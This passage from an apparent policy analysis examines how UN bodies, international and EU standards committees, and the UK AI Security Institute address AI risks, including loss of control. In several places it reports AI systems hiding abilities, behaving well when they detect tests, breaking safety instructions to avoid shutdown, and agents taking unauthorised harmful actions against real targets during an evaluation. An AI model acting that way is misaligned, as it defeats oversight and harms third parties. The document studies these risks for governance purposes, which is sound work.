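AI's breadth is a less convincing reason for several UN bodies to hold general discussions about governing it. In July 2025 the ITU organised its own AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva, with 53 other UN entities, according to its *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). Seven weeks later the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue with a very similar purpose. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU offered the "Ten Pillars" from its event as a contribution to the new one.

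The General Assembly also decided to hold the first Global Dialogue next to the ITU's summit, which saved ministers a separate trip. The ITU may have been protecting its turf by staying at the centre of the subject, cooperating by making room for a newcomer, or both. Busuioc's work on European agencies suggests that agencies cooperate more easily when a partner can't take credit for their work. By that reasoning, a short annual meeting that issues a summary should be fairly easy for the ITU to work with, though the ITU still launched its new commission in the same week.

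The Group of 77 wanted the Global Dialogue to be a separate forum and objected to limiting it to coordinating existing UN events. Such demands from governments can create the duplication that governments also complain about.

### A panel outside the agencies

The scientific panel is useful for separating the agencies' interests from other influences on the agenda, because governments tried to keep the agencies out of its conclusions. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. None may be a UN employee, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The General Assembly appointed them on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and all have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The editors from the United Nations University answer to the panel on matters of substance.

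Keeping industry out was harder. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms.

The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending press freedom in the Philippines. The panel first met in March 2026, held over 60 online meetings and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The UN's climate panel, by comparison, takes six or seven years to complete an assessment.

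The members write that the risk of losing control of AI "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more autonomy, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. A model may hide its abilities, or behave well because it has recognised a test. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members also describe a feedback loop in which developers use AI to build better AI, which makes control harder if the systems eventually outsmart the people in charge.

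The panel is less sure about catastrophic misuse. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel lists the size of this danger among the questions science can't yet settle. It is more definite about hacking. The report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Concentration of power has its own section. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, while private firms produced 91% of notable AI models. The members worry that such concentration could help authoritarians and weaken democratic accountability. This danger doesn't fit neatly under either near-term harms or catastrophic risk, because it is already developing and could, at worst, cause harm on a very large scale.

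The report also covers present harms at length. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Chatbots that flatter users and confirm their beliefs have been linked to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. The panel describes how cheap fake content lets dishonest politicians dismiss real evidence as fabricated.

The report's main chapter has eight findings. By a rough count, two are mostly about capabilities advancing faster than tests and agents outpacing oversight, two are about damage to public information and human rights, and four are about who controls AI, whose languages it serves, which countries can influence it and what they need to benefit from it. Another reader might sort one or two of them differently, but access and capacity clearly take up a lot of the report, and loss of control also gets substantial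 attention.

The topics the panel names for its planned shorter briefs, by contrast, are the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the use of AI in areas such as space, courts and financial markets. The list doesn't include loss of control or biological misuse. It is explicitly open-ended, and the panel may see little point in repeating the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio already leads. But if the next few briefs follow the list, the panel's output will shift towards subjects that UN agencies already cover.

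The panel's outside experts gave loss of control a prominent place within about three months, whereas the ITU and UNESCO had not made it central to their work in several years. This contrast offers some support for the turf explanation, but the panel differs from the agencies in more than its independence. Many of its members are AI researchers, who could be expected to share their field's concerns. They also wrote in 2026, with evidence about deceptive models and Mythos that nobody had when UNESCO drafted its Recommendation.

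Professional background seems to matter among the experts too. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio, a safety researcher, said that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Gill, who heads an office that works for 193 governments, talked about the countries that lack the institutions, skills and data to benefit. Both remarks are what one would expect given the speakers' jobs. Ressa fits the pattern less well, since she warned of risks "to our species", a concern far outside her field of press freedom.

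Governments, rather than agencies defending their turf, created the clearest gap in the panel's coverage of catastrophic risk. Their resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Chatham House pointed out that it isn't obvious how such a panel should treat technology with both civilian and military uses. A state that used AI to design a pathogen could cause one of the worst AI-related disasters, and the UN's scientists may not study that risk.

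### What governments discussed in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the panel published. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the panel had an hour on the first morning to present its findings. A ministers' session on "harnessing the benefits of AI for all" followed, and afternoon sessions covered AI's opportunities and implications and the divides between countries. However, the co-chairs had made safe AI one of their four themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

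The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, later identified four areas where views seemed to be converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development (weighed against its risks), the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. The panel had also stressed all four.

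A list of areas of agreement would omit loss of control if governments had argued about it for hours without agreeing. Such a list is therefore better evidence of what 163 delegations could accept than of what they feared.

UN officials used much more alarming language than the programme did. UN News introduced the event under the headline *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Kawamori, 2026). In his opening speech, Guterres said that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with, and that an experiment was being run on our societies "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

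Two months later Volker Türk gave his speech about existential risk. So the most senior UN officials were more willing to talk about extreme dangers than you would expect from the programmes of the agencies below them. It would be more informative to know whether either man's office has since hired anyone to work on loss of control.

### Is the UN too keen on development?

Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher in Canada, argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026) that the UN is undermining its scientific panel's warning about concentrated power. McNeil thinks the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable and mainly asks how more countries can take part. If poor countries catch up by renting American computers and models, a few companies become even more powerful. Even a country that builds its own data centre may still depend on foreign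 chips, cloud services and software.

Guterres proposed the global AI fund, and the panel wrote only that it "may help", so McNeil slightly overstates the panel's position when he presents the fund as its proposed solution. But McNeil is right that the panel describes the concentration of power in detail and offers no way to redistribute control. This is partly because the panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policies.

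Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argues in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* that the UN deals with how people use AI and how it affects them, but has no presence where companies build and test the most capable models. He proposes a small UN unit that would evaluate models under voluntary agreements with developers, as British and American government testers already do. If he is right, the UN will tend to learn about dangerous models from others, even if its officials take the danger seriously.

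Most UN members put access to AI and capacity building first. In March 2025 the Group of 77 insisted that the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance keep their focus on sustainable development. Rich countries accepted similar language. The General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States sponsored, had sustainable development in its title.

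Governments strengthened this emphasis as they negotiated the 2025 resolution. In the June draft, one of the Dialogue's topics was "capacity gaps". By August, that item had grown to about 40 words on training, access to applications and high-performance computing in developing countries, while the item on safe, secure and trustworthy systems had hardly changed. UN staff may have suggested some of the new language, but it closely matches what developing countries had been asking for in public.

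So the development framing seems to reflect what the UN's member states want more than competition between agencies, though the two can reinforce each other. An agency that runs training programmes has good reason to agree with a government that wants training, and neither has much reason to raise a danger that training won't fix.

Capacity-building can also improve safety. The panel points out that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and suggests that countries could build national or regional AI safety institutes. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the experts to assess a frontier model. Providing those experts would build capacity and also reduce catastrophic risk. Buying governments cloud computing credits would do much less for safety, but would appear under the same heading in a UN budget.

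### Is the UN trying to gain power over AI?

In 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres's advisory body on AI circulated a draft that proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a global fund and a New York office to manage them. The core proposals also appeared in a separate UN agreement while the experts were still debating them. In an essay that year for the think tank CEPA, Fiona Alexander, a former US Department of Commerce official, called this a "backroom UN power grab" and mentioned speculation that Guterres was building an empire.

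The timing she describes suggests that officials in New York knew what they wanted before the advice was final. Her essay also takes a side in the contest, favouring the UN's specialised agencies, which she considers more open than headquarters. She is sceptical of UN control in general, and recalls that authoritarian governments once tried to use the ITU to gain more say over the internet.

Guterres's staff gained very little power, if that was what they wanted. The draft proposed two policy dialogues a year, but governments agreed to one, lasting up to two days. The panel can't recommend policies, and the resolution that set it up doesn't mention an AI office. Chatham House judged the new bodies "mostly powerless", though it thought they could influence the global agenda.

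Guterres also had a more ambitious goal at first. In June 2023 he said he would favour an international AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, while acknowledging that only member states could create one. Such an agency would need a serious danger to justify it, so a power-seeking official would have had most to gain from talking about catastrophe at that time. Guterres did refer then to experts who compared the threat from AI with nuclear war. He was still warning about AI in July 2026, when a strong UN agency looked much less likely. By then Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, was saying that binding global rules were essentially out of reach.

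That persistence is some evidence against the idea that UN leaders warn of catastrophe mainly to gain power, though an ambitious official could also persist in the hope of gaining power later. Their motives would be easier to judge if governments offered the UN money for AI training but none for AI safety, and officials kept working on safety anyway.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is due to publish its first full report in 2027, and the second Global Dialogue will take place in New York that May. The Dialogue's co-chairs have to seek agreement among governments on priorities for AI governance. In its 2027–28 session, the General Assembly will review the panel and the Dialogue and may decide whether they continue on their present terms. The panel's members and the UN staff who serve them therefore have a reason to please governments, which mostly want access to AI and the capacity to use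 it. If the 2027 report gives less attention to loss of control even though the evidence for it has grown, that would be a sign that the panel is protecting its own future.

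## Standards bodies and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

Like UN agencies, standards bodies can't compel anyone, but regulators in the European Union presume that a company complies with the rules if it follows certain standards. If those standards leave out a danger, companies have one less reason to work on it.

### How a standard is made

The main international committee on AI standards, SC 42, belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, with one vote per country, according to Diab's *AI Overview*, a presentation by the committee's American chair. By September 2025 the committee had 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

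A standard starts as a proposal that countries vote on. They had about 12 weeks to vote on SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), for example, which proposed guidance on the risks of generative AI. Under ISO's rules, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve a proposal. In a committee the size of SC 42, at least five must also promise to supply experts, so a subject with specialists in only two or three countries can fail at this stage.

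The experts then revise drafts until no important party keeps up a serious objection, which is roughly what ISO means by consensus. A full international standard must also win two-thirds of the participating countries' votes in a ballot, with no more than a quarter of all votes negative. If only the 49 participating countries voted, 13 votes against would defeat it. The process often takes about three years.

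Participants in the American committee that feeds into SC 42 have included IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, John Deere and Lockheed Martin, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by INCITS, which runs the committee. These companies know how AI products fail, but they have reason to resist requirements that are expensive or that nobody knows how to meet.

### Tests and paperwork

A technical requirement is of little use unless different people can check it and get the same answer. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain why this is hard for AI in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. A model can give different outputs to the same question, its developer may update it every few weeks, and a small change in the data can greatly lower its score. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories aim for measurements that stay within a known range instead of identical outputs.

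A perfectly repeatable test could still miss the early signs of loss of control, because a dangerous model that can detect that it is being tested could pass in ten different laboratories. A committee may have to wait a long time for an accepted test of deception.

The alternative is to standardise how a company manages its risks. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and records an organisation uses to handle its AI. It has 38 controls, and companies can pay an accredited auditor for a certificate that typically lasts three years, with annual reviews, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has assessed its risks and acted on the results. A developer could include loss of control in its assessment, but it could also record that the risk is negligible and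 probably still get its certificate.

### What the international texts cover

ISO/IEC 42001 lists possible sources of risk, such as a lack of explainability. ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risks, has a similar list. Both lists include the level of automation, which is about as close as they come to loss of control, and neither mentions help with making weapons.

SC 42 did publish a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 8200, in 2024. It covers matters such as how a system hands control to a person, as an autopilot does to a pilot. This is useful, but it doesn't help much if the system deceives the person who is supposed to take over.

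The committee's publications in the year to September 2025 dealt with bias, explainability, data quality, environmental effects, impact assessments, audits and the benefits of AI. Its new projects included incident reporting and the proposed guidance on generative AI, which was to cover copyright and attacks through prompts. One working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" in the business plan for five or more years ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The group works on computational methods, so even this topic may have little to do with safety.

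Better tests might come sooner. In April 2026 Singapore proposed a standard on benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for generative AI, according to Indiplomacy (2026). A shared red-teaming method could apply to biological misuse as easily as to offensive jokes.

The ITU has more than 470 AI standards published or in preparation. In its description of this work (ITU, 2025), most of the examples are uses of AI, such as running networks, monitoring the radio spectrum and making television programmes. The harms it mentions are fake images and video, greenhouse gas emissions and energy use. But in March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. Stokel-Walker reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading work to turn the standard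 into a working test system. That system could put dangerous capabilities on the ITU's agenda, or it could mostly measure how well models answer questions.

NIST, which houses the American testing centre, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, and lists safety, security, privacy and fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It also advises developers to stop safely where "catastrophic risks are present", but gives no test for recognising them. A 2024 companion document on generative AI lists 12 risks, which include easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but not loss of control.

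Outsiders have tried to make this general guidance more specific. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of the most advanced models. The White House's July 2025 AI plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST shortens its list of harms as a result, it will be following the White House's wishes rather than competing for turf.

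### A standard for frontier AI

In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers had made little use of established risk-management standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Two months later, INCITS invited people to help write a standard specifically for such systems. The invitation, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), says the work is about distinct risks to public safety and security, such as advanced cyber and biological threats. It doesn't name loss of control, although the chair of INCITS's AI committee speaks of "increasingly autonomous and capable systems".

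If offices describe problems in terms of the expertise they have (premise 3), we would expect a standards committee to avoid dangers that nobody can yet measure well. This project is a partial exception, and it would be a stronger one if the finished text included requirements on deceptive models. Industry's interests may explain the exception better than the committee's own. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, promoted the project and was due to chair a conference session on it. Developers who already test for cyber and biological misuse would gain from a standard that resembles what they do. They might also sincerely want their competitors to be more careful.

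### Dividing the work

The work of these bodies overlaps a good deal, since at least four of them have published something on managing or testing AI. They have several ways to avoid duplication. ISO, the IEC and the ITU circulate lists of each other's new projects (e.g. ISO, 2026). NIST publishes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of its framework to ISO standards. The Vienna Agreement allows ISO and its European counterpart to develop a standard in parallel, and the Frankfurt Agreement does the same for electrical standards. SC 42 reported in 2025 that it was still discussing how these agreements apply to AI.

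SC 42 has also set up seven joint groups with other committees, on subjects such as health, finance and software testing. One had finished its work by 2025, leaving six joint groups and five ordinary working groups. SC 42 presents its joint groups as an achievement, although Wilson thought agencies are wary of joint ventures. It administers all seven, so each one may extend its influence into a field that another committee knows better. Each also gives the other committee's specialists a say in the result, which is a good reason to have one.

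All these arrangements deal with subjects that somebody has already taken up. A committee can read a list of new projects to see what the others have started, but nobody has the job of looking for risks they have all left out.

### Europe's standards for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The law states these duties in general terms and leaves the details to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators assume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*.

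In 2021, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards. The European Commission sent its request for standards in 2023 and revised it in 2025. According to The European Files, the request covers ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, with a focus on health, safety and fundamental rights. Loss of control is not one of the ten, though human oversight is related to it. A person who can overrule a hiring program has some control over it, but the same arrangement might not restrain a model that can copy itself elsewhere.

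In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how it would judge the resulting standards. Under its reviewers' checklist, tests should be reproducible, companies should be able to show compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A committee that wants its standard to pass this review has good reason to leave out dangers that are hard to test for.

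The complaint behind this reply came from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. It said that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission answered that a survey within JTC 21 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts. But the Commission has no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. An "independent" could also be a consultant with corporate clients. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

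EU law also influences which outsiders can afford to attend. The Commission funds organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in all kinds of standards work. The consumer group gets about €1.37 million a year. The small-business group runs JTC 21's working group on risk management. Children's rights and equality organisations also take part. None of the groups the Commission names specialises in catastrophic risk, though its list is partial. The EU chose the four subsidised interests in a 2012 law, when few people thought of AI as a danger to humanity.

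The standards are late, and the Commission has urged CEN and CENELEC to speed up. It can write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. In October 2025 the two bodies asked JTC 21 to hand six of its most delayed drafts to a small drafting group (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Fear of losing the work to the Commission might explain that decision, but so would an ordinary deadline. In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

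CEN and CENELEC could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001 because the Commission had found that its idea of risk differed from the AI Act's. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO's definition, a lawsuit or a missed sales target can count as a risk. The difference is close to Rothstein and colleagues' distinction between risks to an institution and risks to the public, although ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society.

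### The Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and the EU's two legislative bodies added one later, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Providers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are roughly large-scale dangers from the models' advanced capabilities. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers.

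These companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. They wrote successive drafts and took comments from companies, civil society and other experts, but no national delegations voted on the text. The safety part took nine months, according to the drafters' statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025.

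Companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they are also expected to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of danger.

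Much of the Code relies on management processes, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Companies have to say who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking each risk, and must give those people enough staff, money and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). But while a company using ISO/IEC 42001 largely draws up its own list of risks, a company that signs the Code must include loss of control.

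The Code also covers dangers that nobody can measure well. Under its preamble, the precautionary principle applies to systemic risks for which scientific data are poor or missing, and signatories are to consider where current research trends are leading. The checklist for harmonised standards, which includes reproducible tests, instead favours risks that can be measured.

The AI Office had the clearest mandate for loss of control, but the drafters doubted that it had enough staff to supervise all this. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". Monitoring seems to have improved since. In November 2026 the office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The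 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Why the two European lists differ

The AI Office supervises the Code, and five of its officials are registered observers of JTC 21. If its staff's preferences decided which risks appear, the two lists should be more alike than they are.

Most of the difference comes from the law. The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems only, so the committee never got to decide whether a standard for general-purpose models should cover loss of control. The Code's drafters worked from the AI Act, which already mentioned that risk. *Recital 110* on the European Commission's AI Act site lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The wording about control echoes the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed a month before the EU reached a deal on the Act.

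A lack of agreed measurements can't be the whole explanation either. Fundamental rights are also hard to measure, and Bisconti and Galisai point out that bias depends heavily on context, yet JTC 21 is writing standards on both because the law requires them. Committees can evidently turn a vague harm into procedures if an authority asks them to.

The choice of drafters made a small difference. Recital 110 also mentions bias and discrimination, and the Code's first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Drafters with a background in civil rights might have fought harder to keep it on the main list. But the drafters also had a legal reason for the change, because systemic risks are supposed to be specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker software can also discriminate.

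It is harder to say how much expertise mattered, because the two groups of drafters had different instructions. The Commission could test this by asking JTC 21 for a harmonised standard on systemic risk. If the committee kept loss of control as prominent as it is in the Code, that would suggest the law had made the difference. If it reduced the subject to record-keeping, the committee's habits and membership would look more important. Some preparation has begun. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares developers' safety policies with existing standards. Marta Ziosi, one of the Code's vice-chairs, led the work.

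Standards bodies can reply that they write what legislators request, and for JTC 21 this is largely true. The Commission can cite a harmonised standard only if it requested the standard first, as CEN and CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026) explains to new committee officers. But legislators also know what standards bodies are good at. Since 1985 the EU has written many product laws expecting standards to supply the technical details, and this may have encouraged it to regulate AI through requirements that companies can document and auditors can check.

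The reply is weaker for SC 42 and the ITU, because their members can propose almost any AI topic without waiting for a legislature. In 2018 SC 42 asked to add societal concerns to its programme, and ISO agreed. SC 42's members could have proposed a standard on catastrophic misuse or deceptive models in the same way.

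## The UK AI Security Institute and its counterparts

The British government set up the AI Security Institute to invent reliable tests for AI dangers, whereas standards committees mostly wait until such tests exist. The institute now works on loss of control, among other risks, and both evidence of the risk and competition for turf could explain why. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations, since it shows whether staff or ministers acted first, or whether outside incidents came before either.

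### Ministers chose the subject

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, largely to help Britain build and adopt large AI models. Its chair, appointed in June, was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and was mainly assessing the dangers of the most advanced models. In November it became the AI Safety Institute.

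The public debate explains this change better than staff ambitions do, because there were hardly any staff. Hogarth later said that the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. That spring, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Industry may therefore have influenced the institute's subject from the start.

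The government took an interest in such risks before it had expertise in them, as UNESCO did with bioethics. It then hired people who already worried about them, including Geoffrey Irving, who became research director after working on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The government defined AI safety broadly. In *AI safety*, Rough (2026) explains to members of parliament that it meant the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. The institute's remit was much narrower because it was limited to "frontier" AI. It excluded, for example, a simple program that wrongly refused people welfare benefits, even if the program hurt many people.

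Within that limit, the institute initially planned to study a fairly wide range of risks: misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. It also looked at bias, which came up in a progress report in early 2024.

### A new name and a shorter list

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risks, and said a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

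Ministers clearly initiated the change, although Kyle also said that the institute's work would stay the same. Three days earlier the US vice-president, JD Vance, had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. A wish to please Washington would explain the new name. A simple turf theory does not easily explain the change, because the institute gave up a subject. A theory based on autonomy explains it better, since staff may have been glad to avoid arguments about free speech, but there is no public evidence that they asked to.

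AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, which carries its own security risks. An institute with defence partners probably has less reason to investigate those risks.

The institute gained staff to work on fraud and child abuse images, which are near-term harms, so its rename was not a turn from near-term harms to catastrophes. It kept the dangers that involve a criminal or a hostile state and lost those that would naturally fall to a civil-rights body.

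Loss of control involves neither a criminal nor an enemy, and it wasn't among the department's examples, but it stayed on the institute's agenda. The institute's May 2025 research agenda included autonomous systems and methods for controlling them. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Staff evidently had some room to choose what to work on, as premise 2 requires, though ministers approved the fund and were happy to announce it.

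They also kept working on some effects on society. Researchers at the institute helped run experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to chatbots about politics, to measure how much the chatbots changed their opinions. This topic is quite close to free speech. In a survey for the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, about a third of participants said they had used AI for emotional support or company.

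The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the trends report put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of how the government thinks about AI, according to Computer Weekly. He hoped this would help the country benefit from AI. A testing office is useful to a minister who wants growth partly because it can reassure people.

### An accident during a test

On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff had been running a cybersecurity challenge that gave AI models access to the open internet, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. They ran it 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took harmful or potentially harmful action against real people and organisations without permission, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering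 it, and the institute published its account a week later.

The disclosure is weak evidence about the institute's motives. An office that cared only about avoiding blame would have wanted to keep quiet, but going public also supported the institute's case that capable agents are hard to control. The disclosure does show that the staff had direct experience of the problem.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in September to ask what reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). This time politicians were responding to events, but they didn't all respond in the same way. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October the government was struggling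 to agree on which risks new rules should address.

### The letter of 29 November

A four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, is the hardest case for either explanation. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned him about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models, and the directors wrote that full self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

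Their main conclusion was that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, which they prefaced with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". They were firmer that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations", and they saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The letter also covered hacking. The institute had previously found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

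Burnham used the letter the next day before the Liaison Committee, which consists of Commons committee chairs. He told them that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", and asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the compact would rest on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and confidence that AI is a force for good.

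This gave the institute several new tasks. It is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other governments.

The passages Burnham quoted are warnings rather than requests. The AI Security Institute published practical proposals the same day in a companion piece, *Technical primer*, which covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. Companies hold much of that evidence, and the institute would be an obvious body to receive it.

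### Turf or evidence?

On the turf reading, the directors had good institutional reasons to issue the warning. Two months earlier, the institute's access to new models had come under threat, and it had no legal right to that access. It also faced growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. A danger that only expert testers can assess makes those testers more important, and the institute ended the week with a larger international role. Even the words "highly uncertain" could protect the directors, who can cite them if nothing happens and cite the warning if something does.

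One reading is that the primer reports what the directors had learned from their tests and recent incidents. AI agents had attacked real targets during the institute's own evaluation, and the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The primer also says that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down, which someone writing only to persuade might have left out.

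The timing counts somewhat against the turf reading. The government had already announced another £500 million in the Budget, to be shared between testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so that money can't have resulted from the letter. The institute had also regained access to new models in October. But officials could have given the same warnings privately before the Budget, and they could have been thinking about the next Budget.

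It isn't clear that the staff acted first. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, and he had been talking to the institute for several days. The letter arrived just in time for his committee appearance. His office may have asked for it, in which case it is better evidence of what the prime minister wanted to say than of the institute's ambitions. The distinction between staff and politicians is also blurry, since one of the directors, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street.

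The evidence reading also has a weakness. The institute measures AI's hacking ability directly, but progress at hacking doesn't show how close AI is to running a research laboratory. To judge that, outsiders rely heavily on what companies say about their own work. Burnham checked with company leaders, who know the most but have interests of their own.

The two readings can both be true, since officials can believe a warning and benefit from it. They do make different predictions, however:

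- If progress on the institute's tests slows down, staff guided by evidence should soften their warnings publicly, even when a budget is under discussion. Staff guided by turf should find a new reason for alarm.
- Staff guided by evidence should support giving the same access and data to rival testers, or to a separate regulator, if that would reduce the risk. Staff protecting their turf should want to be the only ones with access.
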